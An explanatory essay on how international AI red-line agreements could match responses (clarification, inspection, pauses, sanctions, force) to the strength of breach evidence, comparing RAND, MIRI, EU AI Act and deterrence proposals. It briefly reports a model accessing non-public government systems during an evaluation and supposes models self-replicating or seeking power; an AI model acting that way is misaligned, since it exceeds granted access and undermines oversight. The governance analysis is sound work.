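# Matching the response to the strength of the evidence when an AI red line may have been crossed

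## The choice a single breach threshold forces, and the graded alternative

An AI red line is an AI behaviour, capability or use that an agreement prohibits outright. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article by civil-society campaigners on the OECD's AI policy website, divides these prohibitions into two kinds. Some restrict what people may do with AI, for example by banning its use for social scoring or mass surveillance of public spaces. Others restrict how a system is designed, for example by requiring that it never help with a biological weapon or claim to be human, whatever its user tells it to do. Design rules are harder to satisfy, because a rule is broken if even one user tricks the system into doing what it prohibits.

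On 22 September 2025, a coalition of more than 50 organisations and 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel and Turing prize winners, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. At a summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union had already committed to identifying risk thresholds that the most advanced AI systems must not cross without effective mitigation.

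Most of the argument about red lines concerns where to draw them, but an agreement also needs a procedure for when one party suspects another of crossing one. Somebody, perhaps a council of the parties or a technical secretariat, has to be able to issue a breach finding, the formal decision that a party has crossed a red line. Sanctions would normally follow from that finding. But the evidence will often fit an innocent explanation about as well as a guilty one.

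### Why the evidence will often be ambiguous

An engineer who reports that her employer secretly ran a banned experiment may be right, or she may have seen only part of a lawful project and guessed the rest. A foreign government that receives her documents also has to consider who else handled them on the way. Computing records avoid the risk that a witness is acting on a grudge, but they are hardly clearer. If a data centre draws far more power than its declared work explains, the cause could be a forbidden training run, an undeclared customer or just bad bookkeeping.

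Even test results can be ambiguous. Suppose evaluators watch a model copy its own files to another machine. That might be the self-replication that the agreement bans, or an artefact of a test whose design strongly encouraged the copying. Better access to the model doesn't always settle which it was, because even developers often cannot trace why a large language model produced a particular output.

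OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government system, during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The company said it had no evidence that the model reached records tied to individual patients. To an administrator in Australia who had only the access logs, this could have looked like a deliberate intrusion. The researcher Christopher LaRoche worried about a higher-stakes case. He wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

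A second source of doubt is the red line itself, which usually has a grey area between clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct. A ban on self-replication is fairly crisp, but a ban on "power-seeking" is much less so. An AI agent that acquires extra computing capacity to finish a harmless task for its user has, in some sense, increased its power. The parties could know everything the agent did and still disagree about whether it broke the rule. Inspectors can't do much to resolve that disagreement, but drafters can narrow the grey area by working through cases in advance.

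### One threshold, two errors

Suppose the agreement allows only one response, a breach finding with sanctions, and the deciding body issues it whenever its confidence reaches a set level. Confidence here means p, the probability that a breach occurred given the evidence so far. The body can make two kinds of error. A false finding (false positive) is a breach finding against a party that complied. A missed breach (false negative) is a real breach that draws no finding.

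An invented example shows how they are connected. Over several years the body receives 100 alerts. Unknown to it, 25 stem from real breaches and 75 have innocent explanations. It sorts the alerts by the strength of the evidence, and stronger evidence does go with a higher share of breaches. In each row, the last two columns give the errors that result if the body issues a finding on every alert in that row and the rows above it.

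| Evidence | Real breaches | Innocent alerts | Confidence p | False findings | Missed breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 9 | 1 | 90% | 1 | 16 |
| Strong | 9 | 6 | 60% | 7 | 7 |
| Moderate | 5 | 20 | 20% | 27 | 2 |
| Weak | 2 | 48 | 4% | 75 | 0 |

A 90% threshold produces one false finding against an innocent party and leaves 16 breaches unanswered. Lowering it to 60% catches nine more breaches but adds six false findings. The next step down is a worse trade-off, catching five more breaches and adding 20 false findings. The last step is much worse still, catching two more breaches and adding 48 false findings.

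The numbers are arbitrary, but the pattern would be the same with others. Lowering the threshold leaves all the existing findings in place and adds new ones. Each new finding either catches a real breach that would have been missed or wrongly treats an innocent alert as a breach. So with the same evidence, moving the threshold can only trade one kind of error for the other.

How much of each error to accept depends on how much harm each one does, and a formula for the threshold can be derived from those harms. With AI red lines, both errors could do a lot of harm. A false finding puts sanctions on a government that kept its word, and that government may well decide there is no point in staying in the agreement. A missed breach leaves the banned system running, and anyone who notices learns that cheating works.

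One way around the problem might be to shift the burden of proof to developers. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* proposes that they should have to demonstrate before release that their systems will stay within the lines, as nuclear operators must show extraordinarily low failure probabilities before they switch a plant on. A missing demonstration is easy to spot, so much of the ambiguity would disappear. But the article concedes that the developers of many current language models probably could not provide one. If regulators applied the rule strictly, they would bar all of those systems, including harmless ones, which is roughly what happens to the innocent in the bottom row of the table. The article accepts this result and would have the developers redesign their systems. It is unclear whether governments would accept it too, and the rule would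 not catch a system trained in secret, so the parties to the agreement would still have to weigh hints in that case.

### Keeping the high threshold and adding cheaper steps below it

The graded alternative keeps the threshold for breach findings and sanctions high, but allows mild, reversible responses to weaker suspicion. The result is a response ladder, in which each rung is a response with its own threshold and more severe responses require more confidence. A low rung might be a clarification request, a formal question that the suspected party must answer by a deadline, and the next might be extra monitoring. Higher rungs might include a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at another party's request, or a precautionary pause, a temporary halt to the suspected activity while somebody checks the facts. None of these steps is a finding of guilt. Draft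 AI treaties and EU law already contain parts of such a ladder.

In the 100-alert example, the body could keep the threshold for findings at 90% and have every alert in the "strong" row, where p is 60%, trigger a challenge inspection. There are 15 of these alerts, nine real and six innocent. Infallible inspectors would confirm the nine and clear the six. The body would then issue findings on 18 real breaches instead of nine, and the false findings would stay at one. Missed breaches would drop from 16 to seven. Lowering the threshold to 60% also left seven missed breaches, but it produced seven false findings instead of one.

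Now suppose the inspections find nothing that changes anyone's opinion, perhaps because the servers have been wiped or the inspectors went to the wrong site. Each of the 15 cases still has a 60% chance of being a violation. Weeks or months later, the body faces the same choice between convicting six innocent parties and letting nine guilty ones go. Meanwhile, the six compliant parties have had to put up with an inspection, and the nine violators have had extra time.

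Both outcomes come from the same ladder with the same thresholds and differ only in how much the inspection revealed. The trade-off between the two errors holds for fixed evidence, so the ladder avoids it only to the extent that its lower rungs change the evidence, and otherwise postpones it. Real inspections will fall somewhere between the two extremes, so how far each rung moves p matters most in judging a ladder. The remaining practical questions are whether the suspected party can refuse, how long the climb takes compared with how fast the harm arrives, and how much the questioning and halting burden parties who did nothing wrong.

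A precautionary pause differs slightly from the other responses because it only limits the damage while other steps determine whether the training run was illegal. Without an inquiry alongside it, a pause gives temporary protection but doesn't settle whether the run was illegal.

Both errors can still occur on the lower rungs, so each rung has its own version of the table. Inspecting a compliant party is a small false alarm, and failing to request clarification about a real breach is a small miss. The hope is that mistakes on the low rungs do little enough harm that the body can set those thresholds low and accept many false alarms, which it could never do with sanctions.

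### Confidence and gravity are different scales

"Graded response" can also mean matching the response to the gravity of the offence rather than to confidence that it occurred, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Criminal law grades in both ways. Courts punish murder more heavily than shoplifting because it is a graver offence. Within a single case, the law also requires stronger evidence for more serious action. Police in the United States may briefly stop somebody on reasonable suspicion but need probable cause for an arrest, and a court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

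Gravity and confidence can rank two cases in opposite orders. A laboratory that admits to filing a mandatory report two weeks late has certainly committed a trivial breach. An anonymous tip that another laboratory let a model copy itself onto outside servers alleges one of the gravest breaches, but may have only a 5% chance of being true. Grading by gravity alone would impose the heaviest penalty on the second laboratory because of a tip. Under a confidence ladder, that laboratory would face questions and perhaps an inspection.

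The severity of a suspected breach still matters on a confidence ladder. When the breach could be catastrophic, it is reasonable to take protective steps, such as sending inspectors, on weaker evidence. But severity doesn't make the evidence any stronger, and a body that forgets this will gradually come to punish parties based on how frightening the accusation is.

### Where things stand

No treaty on AI red lines with inspections is in force. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom The Straits Times also quoted, thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". According to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's Greek summary of Politico's reporting, Britain hopes to use its G20 presidency to broker an international AI safety "pact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, but few people know what form the pact would take.

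The United States and China have agreed on something smaller, a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Their leaders agreed to set up the channel at the Washington summit in September 2026, and to hold the next round of their AI dialogue in November, according to Xinhua, in *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The first round was also held that September, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). The White House prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and uses it for the dialogue.

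By mid-November, neither government had said publicly what would trigger such a channel or what would happen next, the details that matter for a response ladder. EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what either side should do after an alert. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described a way for each government to notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. A clarification request would instead come from the government that suspects a breach, and the suspected government would have to answer. A channel could carry both kinds of message, but neither side has announced any duty to reply.

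People close to the talks have at least thought about this. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to Chinese state television, listed possible topics for the November round. The two sides might define what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control, which would grade cases by severity. They might also settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should follow when a side fails to report. Agreeing on that last item would be a first step toward a graded set of responses, though so far it is only a commentator's suggestion.

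It is unconfirmed whether the November round of the officials' dialogue took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, with no major breakthrough, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times. Trump then told reporters that the two would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ noted in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) that nobody had explained what these would be or how they would apply. UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the officials' dialogue, a separate event, for 27 November. No other outlet seems to have given that date, and no account of the session, published trigger or follow-up step seems to have appeared.

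The Shenzhen talks did produce one thing that resembles a red line. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough. If one government later suspected the other of letting software order a strike, it could see the strike but not whether an officer had reviewed and approved the recommendation, and the two governments have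 announced no procedure for finding out.

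## The response ladders written for AI so far

The United States and China have not said what follows an alert on their new incident channel, but others have written down such steps. In 2025 a team of researchers, most of them at the American policy research organisation RAND, listed five responses to ambiguous evidence. A draft treaty from the same year sets deadlines for several of its steps. The European Union has put graded powers into law, but it can use them only against companies.

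Much of the technical work on AI agreements doesn't reach the question of when to respond. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing agreements by controlling the specialised chips that train advanced AI. Six include challenge inspections, but Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they treat detection "as the endpoint of the analysis" and leave what should trigger a response to future research.

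The gap affects their technical conclusions too. They expect monitoring to work inside declared data centres partly because somebody can cut the power to the chips if doubts remain after every other check. But that would itself be a response to ambiguous evidence, and somebody would have to decide how much doubt justifies it. Without a rule for that decision, it is hard to know whether the power could be cut if a powerful government objected.

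### Five responses to an ambiguous finding

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could check one another's large-scale use of AI chips without exposing each other's secrets. A short appendix considers what the verification body should do when its evidence is inconclusive, and lists five options in order of escalation: requests for clarification, focused investigation, more intrusive verification, precautionary pauses, and partial penalties or threats.

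An honest party could easily end up on this ladder because of one of the checks that Baker and colleagues propose. The checking body estimates how much computation a data centre's chips have done, using readings such as power draw, and compares the estimate with the work the operator declared. The estimate depends on an assumption about software efficiency, because inefficient software gets less useful work out of the same chips. A cautious body would assume high efficiency, since otherwise a cheat with very good software could run extra work unnoticed. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some honest operators might then be unable to account for all the estimated computation.

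As an invented example, suppose the body assumes that chips do useful work at 50% of their theoretical maximum, but an honest operator manages only 35%. The operator's records will then cover only 70% of the computation the body estimated. A secret training run could leave the same 30% gap.

The body would first ask the operator for clarification, and the operator might respond with efficiency logs. Baker and colleagues think simple requests could settle some cases. They cite the standing consultative commissions of arms control, where experts from both sides deal with ambiguities and technical violations as they come up.

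If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the body can open a focused investigation, which applies the ordinary methods of verification more intensively to the suspicious area. Inspectors might sample more chips, re-run more of the declared work or interview more of the staff. This would be too expensive to do everywhere all the time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, similarly responds to some ambiguous findings by taking a fresh inventory of a nuclear facility, which it describes as "time consuming and costly". Baker and colleagues see one advantage in the expense, because operators who want to avoid it will keep better records.

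They also argue that a focused investigation resolves at least part of the ambiguity whether or not it finds anything. That seems right for the efficiency gap, since re-running the declared work would show whether the software is that inefficient. The argument is less convincing when the search would probably find nothing even if the violation had occurred. If a whistleblower alleges a second, undeclared data centre, even a very thorough search of the declared one will barely change p.

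More intrusive verification gives the checking body a different kind of information. In the system that Baker and colleagues propose, automated tests normally return only a yes or a no, so they leak almost nothing about the operator's models or data. If the operator cooperates, the tests could return a few kilobytes instead. The body would learn far more from these, but they could also reveal an algorithm or some of the training data. Beyond that, people could examine the declarations, starting with the operator's own relevant employees. As a last step, the checking body might read the operator's code directly, which Baker and colleagues admit would break the confidentiality that the rest of their design protects.

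A precautionary pause is their emergency measure. In "extreme cases", the body could demand that the suspected party switch off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the investigation. This would rule out a continuing violation on the declared clusters, though they say the cost could be high. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out hidden facilities with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, if the owner actively concealed them. When the suspicion concerns an undeclared site, pausing the declared clusters may be very expensive and would not stop a violation at that site.

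It is also unclear whether a case counts as extreme because the evidence is unusually strong or because the suspected breach is unusually dangerous. Baker and colleagues mention "imminent risks" in the same passage, which suggests that they mean danger and urgency. If so, they put the pause near the top of the list because it is burdensome, but its trigger depends more on how serious the suspected breach is than on how confident anyone is that it happened.

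The last option is to impose part of a penalty, or to impose a penalty with some probability, so that a party can't avoid punishment by splitting one serious violation into many ambiguous ones. Imposing a penalty, unlike imposing a pause, always means taking a position on whether the party is guilty.

The checking body would make most of these decisions, but "the enforcing parties" would decide on penalties. Elsewhere, Baker and colleagues recommend caution with monitoring tools that can also be used to punish, for instance by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They set no deadlines or confidence levels, even though they expect verification to produce a probability, such as 90% confidence that a party is complying. Their five options are therefore ranked by cost and intrusiveness, and whoever adopts the list would have to add any requirement that the costlier options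 need stronger evidence.

### A draft treaty with deadlines

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence a serious threat to human survival. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban new training runs using more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A technical body would do most of the checking, and an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its initial members, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues say the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

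The lowest rung is in Article XI. Any party may raise a concern about another, including about "ambiguous situations", so there is effectively no threshold of evidence. The suspected party has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to provide clarification. Scher and colleagues adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an answer. They halved the time because digital developments spread quickly, and say even five days may be too long. The same explanation appears in the online version of the treaty on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies.

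If the reply does not resolve the issue, the party that raised it can take it to the Executive Council. The Council shares any relevant information it has. It may also ask the technical body to compile further documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. Article XI sets a deadline for the suspected party at the start of this process but none for the Council.

Article X covers challenge inspections, which do require evidence. The Council may call one by consensus "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities". The host government then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Until they enter, other parties may keep the site under surveillance and search the people and vehicles that leave it. Both the government that requested the inspection and the host government must approve the inspectors, who may pass on only information relevant to the treaty. No party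 has to accept more than 20 inspections a year on its territory, unless the Council changes the limit.

If the suspected government took the full five days to reply and the Council agreed immediately, inspectors would enter on the sixth day. The process could also be faster, because Article X lets a party request an inspection directly and lets the Council propose one based on an analysis by the technical body's information division. Inspectors could then enter as soon as 24 hours after the Council's call. Whether this is fast enough depends on the kind of breach.

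The consensus rule could easily matter more than the deadlines. With only the United States and China on the Council, each would have to agree to an inspection of its own data centres, unless the Council's rules made a suspected member stand aside. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council votes against it. As a partial substitute, they let each country run its own verification effort with its intelligence services and require the technical body to share everything it collects with both. This would help with satellite images and monitoring data, but it would not get either country's inspectors into the other's data centres if the host refused.

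The rung above inspection is the breach finding. If the Council "determines there was a violation", it can order extra monitoring or restrictions, require the party to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend that other parties take stronger action. Article XI does not specify how sure the Council has to be. It is also odd that Article XI lists extra monitoring among the consequences of a finding. Extra monitoring is one of the easiest ways to learn more about a suspicion, so a confidence ladder would normally make it available well before a finding.

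The draft also includes a precautionary pause, though it appears in Article VII, among the rules for routine monitoring. When the technical body concludes that its methods "cannot provide sufficient assurance" about how a party is using its chips, the party must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that they stay off. The pause doesn't require anyone to suspect a violation. A new type of chip that the monitoring equipment could not read would be enough to trigger it, even if the probability of a violation were 1%.

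Under this rule, a party gains nothing by sabotaging the cameras, because blinding the monitors leads to a shutdown. But an honest operator with unusual hardware could lose its computing capacity more easily than a suspicious one could be inspected. The technical body can trigger a shutdown on its own assessment, while an inspection requires credible information and the Council's consensus.

### Force on "credible evidence"

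Article XII contains the most serious step, which the draft calls Protective Actions. These range from cyber operations against an AI project to the seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware. A party may take them when there is "credible evidence" that a government or anyone else is conducting, or imminently intends to conduct, prohibited activities aimed at superintelligence. The target does not have to be a party to the treaty.

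The two evidential standards differ by one word, since an inspection requires credible information and a strike requires credible evidence. A lawyer could argue that evidence is stronger than information, and Article XII is also more specific about what the evidence has to show. But the articles on inspections and force don't specify how much stronger it should be, and "credible" often means only that a reasonable person would take something seriously.

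In the invented example of 100 alerts earlier, the number that qualify depends heavily on what counts as "credible". If only the "very strong" and "strong" rows count, 25 alerts qualify, and seven of them are innocent. If the "moderate" row counts too, where p is 20%, 50 qualify, and 27 of them are innocent. For inspections, the looser reading means 25 more site visits, which may be tolerable. For military strikes, more than half of the eligible targets would have done nothing wrong.

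Scher and colleagues require more than credible evidence before a party may use force. Protective Actions must be necessary and proportionate, and parties should use them only as a last resort. Outside emergencies, other measures must come first, and the draft names sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The acting party must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to seize territory or change a government. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and if it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond as it would to other violations.

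These conditions would probably prevent some reckless strikes. The requirement that force be "necessary" could provide much of that protection, since it is hard to see how destroying a compliant data centre could be necessary. But most of the conditions limit when and how a party may use force, and few require it to find out whether the accusation is true. Sanctions and visa bans put pressure on a government without showing what its computers are doing. Clarification and inspection would show this, but they are missing from the list of steps that should come first, although the list is only illustrative. A party could follow the whole sequence and launch an attack without having changed its estimate of p, the probability that the accusation is true.

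The Council's review comes after the event, so it cannot restore a destroyed data centre or bring back staff who were killed. The other parties promise not to retaliate against actions that meet the treaty's requirements, so if the evidence was credible but wrong, a compliant government might have to accept a strike on its own territory without responding.

More severe responses also require fewer governments to agree. A single party may decide to take Protective Actions without a vote, while a visit by inspectors needs consensus. Scher and colleagues allow this because they think governments will act to protect themselves whatever a treaty says. In their view, making the threat explicit strengthens deterrence and allows the treaty to attach conditions. They hope the short deadlines will persuade parties to wait for the Council's ruling before acting.

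Extreme danger is also an argument for acting on weaker evidence. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% risk of human extinction as unacceptable, so they might defend a low threshold for force on those grounds. But Article XII doesn't openly set a low threshold. It leaves each government to decide what counts as credible, and the governments most likely to use the power are rivals of the ones they would use it against.

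### The European Union's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act contains the only one of these ladders in force. Its steps apply to companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and power today's chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses these powers mainly through its AI Office. The ladder doesn't fit red lines exactly, because the Act's outright bans are in a separate chapter. It covers cases where the Commission suspects that a provider has neglected a duty, such as documenting its model, or that the model poses a "systemic risk", a danger large enough to matter across the EU.

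Suppose outside researchers report that a popular model can break into industrial control systems with very little human help. The scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office can respond with a "qualified alert". According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel needs "reason to suspect" that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk", or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The panel's rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also require at least a simple majority of its members to support an alert, because it could have serious consequences for the company.

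An alert allows the Commission to use its other powers but doesn't oblige it to, and the Commission must first inform a board of national representatives. It can also act without an alert. Under the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, a law firm's copy, the Commission may ask for the provider's documentation or other information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". This requires no suspicion, so the confidence threshold is close to zero. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the request is sent. The request must include its legal basis, purpose and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* summary. The deadline therefore varies by case, unlike the fixed five days in the MIRI draft.

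An evaluation of the model is more intrusive than a request for information. The AI Office may evaluate a model to assess compliance if the information from its earlier requests "is insufficient", or to investigate systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. It must first consult the board of national representatives. Outside experts can carry out the evaluation, and the evaluators can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, as the European Commission's *Article 92* summary explains. A provider that refuses can be fined, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes.

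The condition that the information must be insufficient is a clear example of a rule for moving up the ladder. When the question is compliance, the AI Office has to request information first and can move on only if that fails to answer the question. The condition requires that doubt remain, not that p has gone up. A company that sends useless paperwork will meet it, and so will an honest company whose documents don't cover the point. The condition doesn't apply to systemic risks, so in the example of the industrial control systems, the AI Office could go straight from the panel's alert to testing the model.

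Article 93 contains the strongest measures. The Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and each measure must be "necessary and appropriate". In the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, only risk reduction has an extra evidential condition. An evaluation must have given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The clause on withdrawal and recall doesn't repeat this condition or mention an evaluation.

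Read literally, the article requires a completed evaluation and a substantiated concern before the Commission can ask the provider to add a safeguard, but requires neither before the Commission can ask it to take the model off the market. The Commission is unlikely to use this freedom, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate and a company can challenge them in court, where judges would probably want strong evidence for a recall. But that protection comes from general legal principles. The article itself, like the MIRI draft, does not set a clearly higher standard of evidence for its most severe step.

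Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it has to share its preliminary findings and hear the company before it decides. The offences include ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers, refusing access for an evaluation and failing to carry out a measure under Article 93. When the Commission sets the amount, it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

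A fine of a few million euros therefore comes with a more explicit standard of fault than a withdrawal that could cost the same company far more. A reasonable explanation is that a fine is a punishment, which requires a finding of fault, whereas a withdrawal prevents harm and the Commission can end it if the concern turns out to be mistaken. The same reasoning supports precautionary pauses, but it weakens the longer the measure lasts, and Article 93 sets no time limit. A model that has been off the market for a year may have lost its customers for good.

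The structured dialogue can also end a case early. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". In the example, the company might promise to block requests about industrial control systems, and the case could close without anyone establishing how dangerous the model was before. This may be a good result for a regulator, because the promise protects the public whether or not the model was dangerous. A treaty body would find it harder to accept, because the other parties may want to know whether a rival secretly broke a ban, and a promise about future behaviour would not settle that.

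The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so there has been little time for decisions or court judgments to settle what phrases like "substantiated concern" require. Even once they do, an international body could copy only part of the arrangement. The Commission can fine a company that refuses to cooperate, and most large providers want to keep selling in Europe, but it has no comparable leverage over the United States or China.

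### Escalation without a standard of evidence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a different kind of ladder, in which rival governments deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The steps rise from espionage through covert and then open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. A government does not need to be more confident to take a more severe step. It can expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", and only the rival judges whether that belief is justified. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on the steps in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war, and they suggest inspections so that rivals need not rely on spying alone. These measures could reduce accidental escalation and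 give governments better information, but they would not stop a government from attacking a harmless project on a hunch.

The table compares the mildest and most severe responses in each scheme. Withdrawal counts as the most severe EU response because it can cost a provider more than a fine would.

| Ladder | Evidence for the mildest step | Evidence for the most severe step | Who decides on the most severe step | Deadlines |
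|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | An ambiguous finding, for a clarification request | An ambiguous finding, for a partial penalty | The enforcing parties | None |
| Scher and colleagues | A concern, for a clarification request | "Credible evidence", for force | Any single party, with review afterwards | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to clarify, 24 hours to admit inspectors |
| EU AI Act | None, for an information request | "Necessary and appropriate", for withdrawal or recall | The Commission | Set in each information request |
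| Hendrycks and colleagues | None, for espionage | A rival's belief that the risk is unacceptable | The rival government | None |

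## Setting a separate threshold for each rung

None of these ladders sets a level of confidence for each step. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of research questions about preventing an AI catastrophe, treats the shape of the escalation ladder as an open problem best suited to the US government, which has most of the relevant expertise. It also lists as open what "secondary verification", such as sending inspectors or going through logs, could realistically involve. These checks cost more than routine monitoring but are more reliable, so a verifier would use them only after routine monitoring raises an alarm.

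How strong that alarm should be depends on how much the more drastic step would hurt a party that did nothing wrong, and how much harm it would prevent if the breach were real. The deciding body can work out a threshold for every rung from these two quantities.

### The rule for moving up a rung

Suppose the body is choosing between a milder response, i, and a more severe one, j. If the suspected party complied, j does more damage than i. Call the extra loss a. If the breach is real, j prevents some harm that i would have let through. Call that harm b. The body doesn't know which situation it is in, but its confidence in a breach is p. Moving from i to j therefore saves b with probability p and costs a with probability 1 − p. On average, the move is worthwhile when

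p × b > (1 − p) × a

which rearranges to

p > a / (a + b).

The threshold is 50% if a and b are equal, 10% if b is nine times a, and 90% if a is nine times b. Only the ratio matters, so the body can measure losses in any unit. But it should count everything the parties to the agreement care about. For instance, the loss from sanctioning a compliant government includes the chance that this government withdraws from the agreement.

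### An invented example with five responses

The losses in this table are made up. The last column follows from applying the rule to each pair of neighbouring rows.

| Response | Loss if there was a breach | Loss if there was none | Best choice when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 | below 4.8% |
| Clarification request | 80 | 1 | 4.8% to 9.1% |
| Challenge inspection | 50 | 4 | 9.1% to 26.8% |
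| Precautionary pause | 20 | 15 | 26.8% to 75% |
| Sanctions | 5 | 60 | above 75% |

For example, a pause places an extra burden of 11 on a compliant party compared with an inspection (15 minus 4), and prevents an extra 30 of harm if the breach is real (50 minus 20). The threshold for choosing a pause over an inspection is therefore 11/(11 + 30), or 26.8%. Going from a pause to sanctions adds another 45 to the burden on a compliant party and prevents only 15 more harm if the breach is real, so that threshold is 45/(45 + 15), or 75%.

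If the body could only impose sanctions or do nothing, a would be 60 and b would be 95, and the single threshold would be 38.7%. At that level of confidence, both options have an expected loss of 38.7, compared with about 16.9 for a pause. Adding the middle rungs lowers the threshold for a first response from 38.7% to 4.8% and raises the threshold for sanctions to 75%.

Under these thresholds, the body would respond to the 100 alerts from the earlier example by imposing sanctions in the "very strong" row, ordering pauses in the "strong" row and sending inspectors in the "moderate" row. It would do nothing about the "weak" row, where p is 4%, just below the threshold for a clarification request. The losses would total 905. If sanctions were the only response available, the body would sanction everyone in the top two rows, and the losses would total 1,210.

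The table shows a single decision, but an inspection will usually change p, and the body would then apply the rule again with the new value. The breach column assumes that each response comes early enough to prevent the harm, which is optimistic for a breach that does its damage within hours.

### How gravity changes the thresholds

In this rule, the gravity of the suspected breach changes the losses but not p. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) gives an example in which evidence of small-scale chip smuggling warrants a weaker response than evidence of an illegal training run. Suppose the table above describes the training run and the smuggling would do a tenth of the harm, so every number in the breach column is divided by ten. For the smuggling, the threshold for a clarification request then rises to 33%, and the threshold for sanctions to 97%. At 30% confidence,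 the body would order a pause for the training run and take no action on the smuggling.

A more troubling case is a breach ten times worse than in the table, which would lower the threshold for a pause to 3.5% and the threshold for sanctions to 23%. More than three-quarters of the parties sanctioned at 23% would be innocent. Somebody who thinks the banned activity could kill everyone would assume far greater harm, and the threshold for sanctions, or even for force, would fall close to zero.

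The loss from sanctioning a compliant party probably grows with the danger, because a false finding could destroy the agreement that was containing that danger. A small chance of an enormous harm can still outweigh a certain injustice, but if the loss from wrongful sanctions also grows tenfold, to 600, the threshold for sanctions goes back up to about 80%. Inspections and pauses are much less likely to make a government leave, so their thresholds can stay very low. Extreme danger is therefore a good reason to inspect and pause on weak evidence, but a much weaker reason to impose sanctions on it.

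### When a rung earns its place

Adding a rung doesn't necessarily improve a ladder. As Baker and colleagues noted, a pause gives assurance only about declared computing clusters. Suppose the banned training run is at a hidden site, so that switching off the declared clusters leaves the breach loss at 70 instead of 20. The pause is then worse than an inspection whether or not there has been a breach, so it isn't the best choice at any value of p. The body would go straight from inspection to sanctions when p reaches 56/101, or 55.4%.

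A rung can also fail less obviously. If the pause reduced the breach loss to 45, it would be better than an inspection when the breach was real. But the threshold for moving from inspection to pause would be 69%, and the threshold for moving from pause to sanctions would be only 53%, so any evidence strong enough to justify a pause would already justify sanctions.

A more severe rung must prevent some harm that the milder rung would not, and the threshold for moving onto a rung must be lower than the threshold for moving past it. The second condition means that each step up the ladder must burden compliant parties more per unit of harm it prevents than the step before. If a step burdens them less per unit, the body should skip the rung between the two steps.

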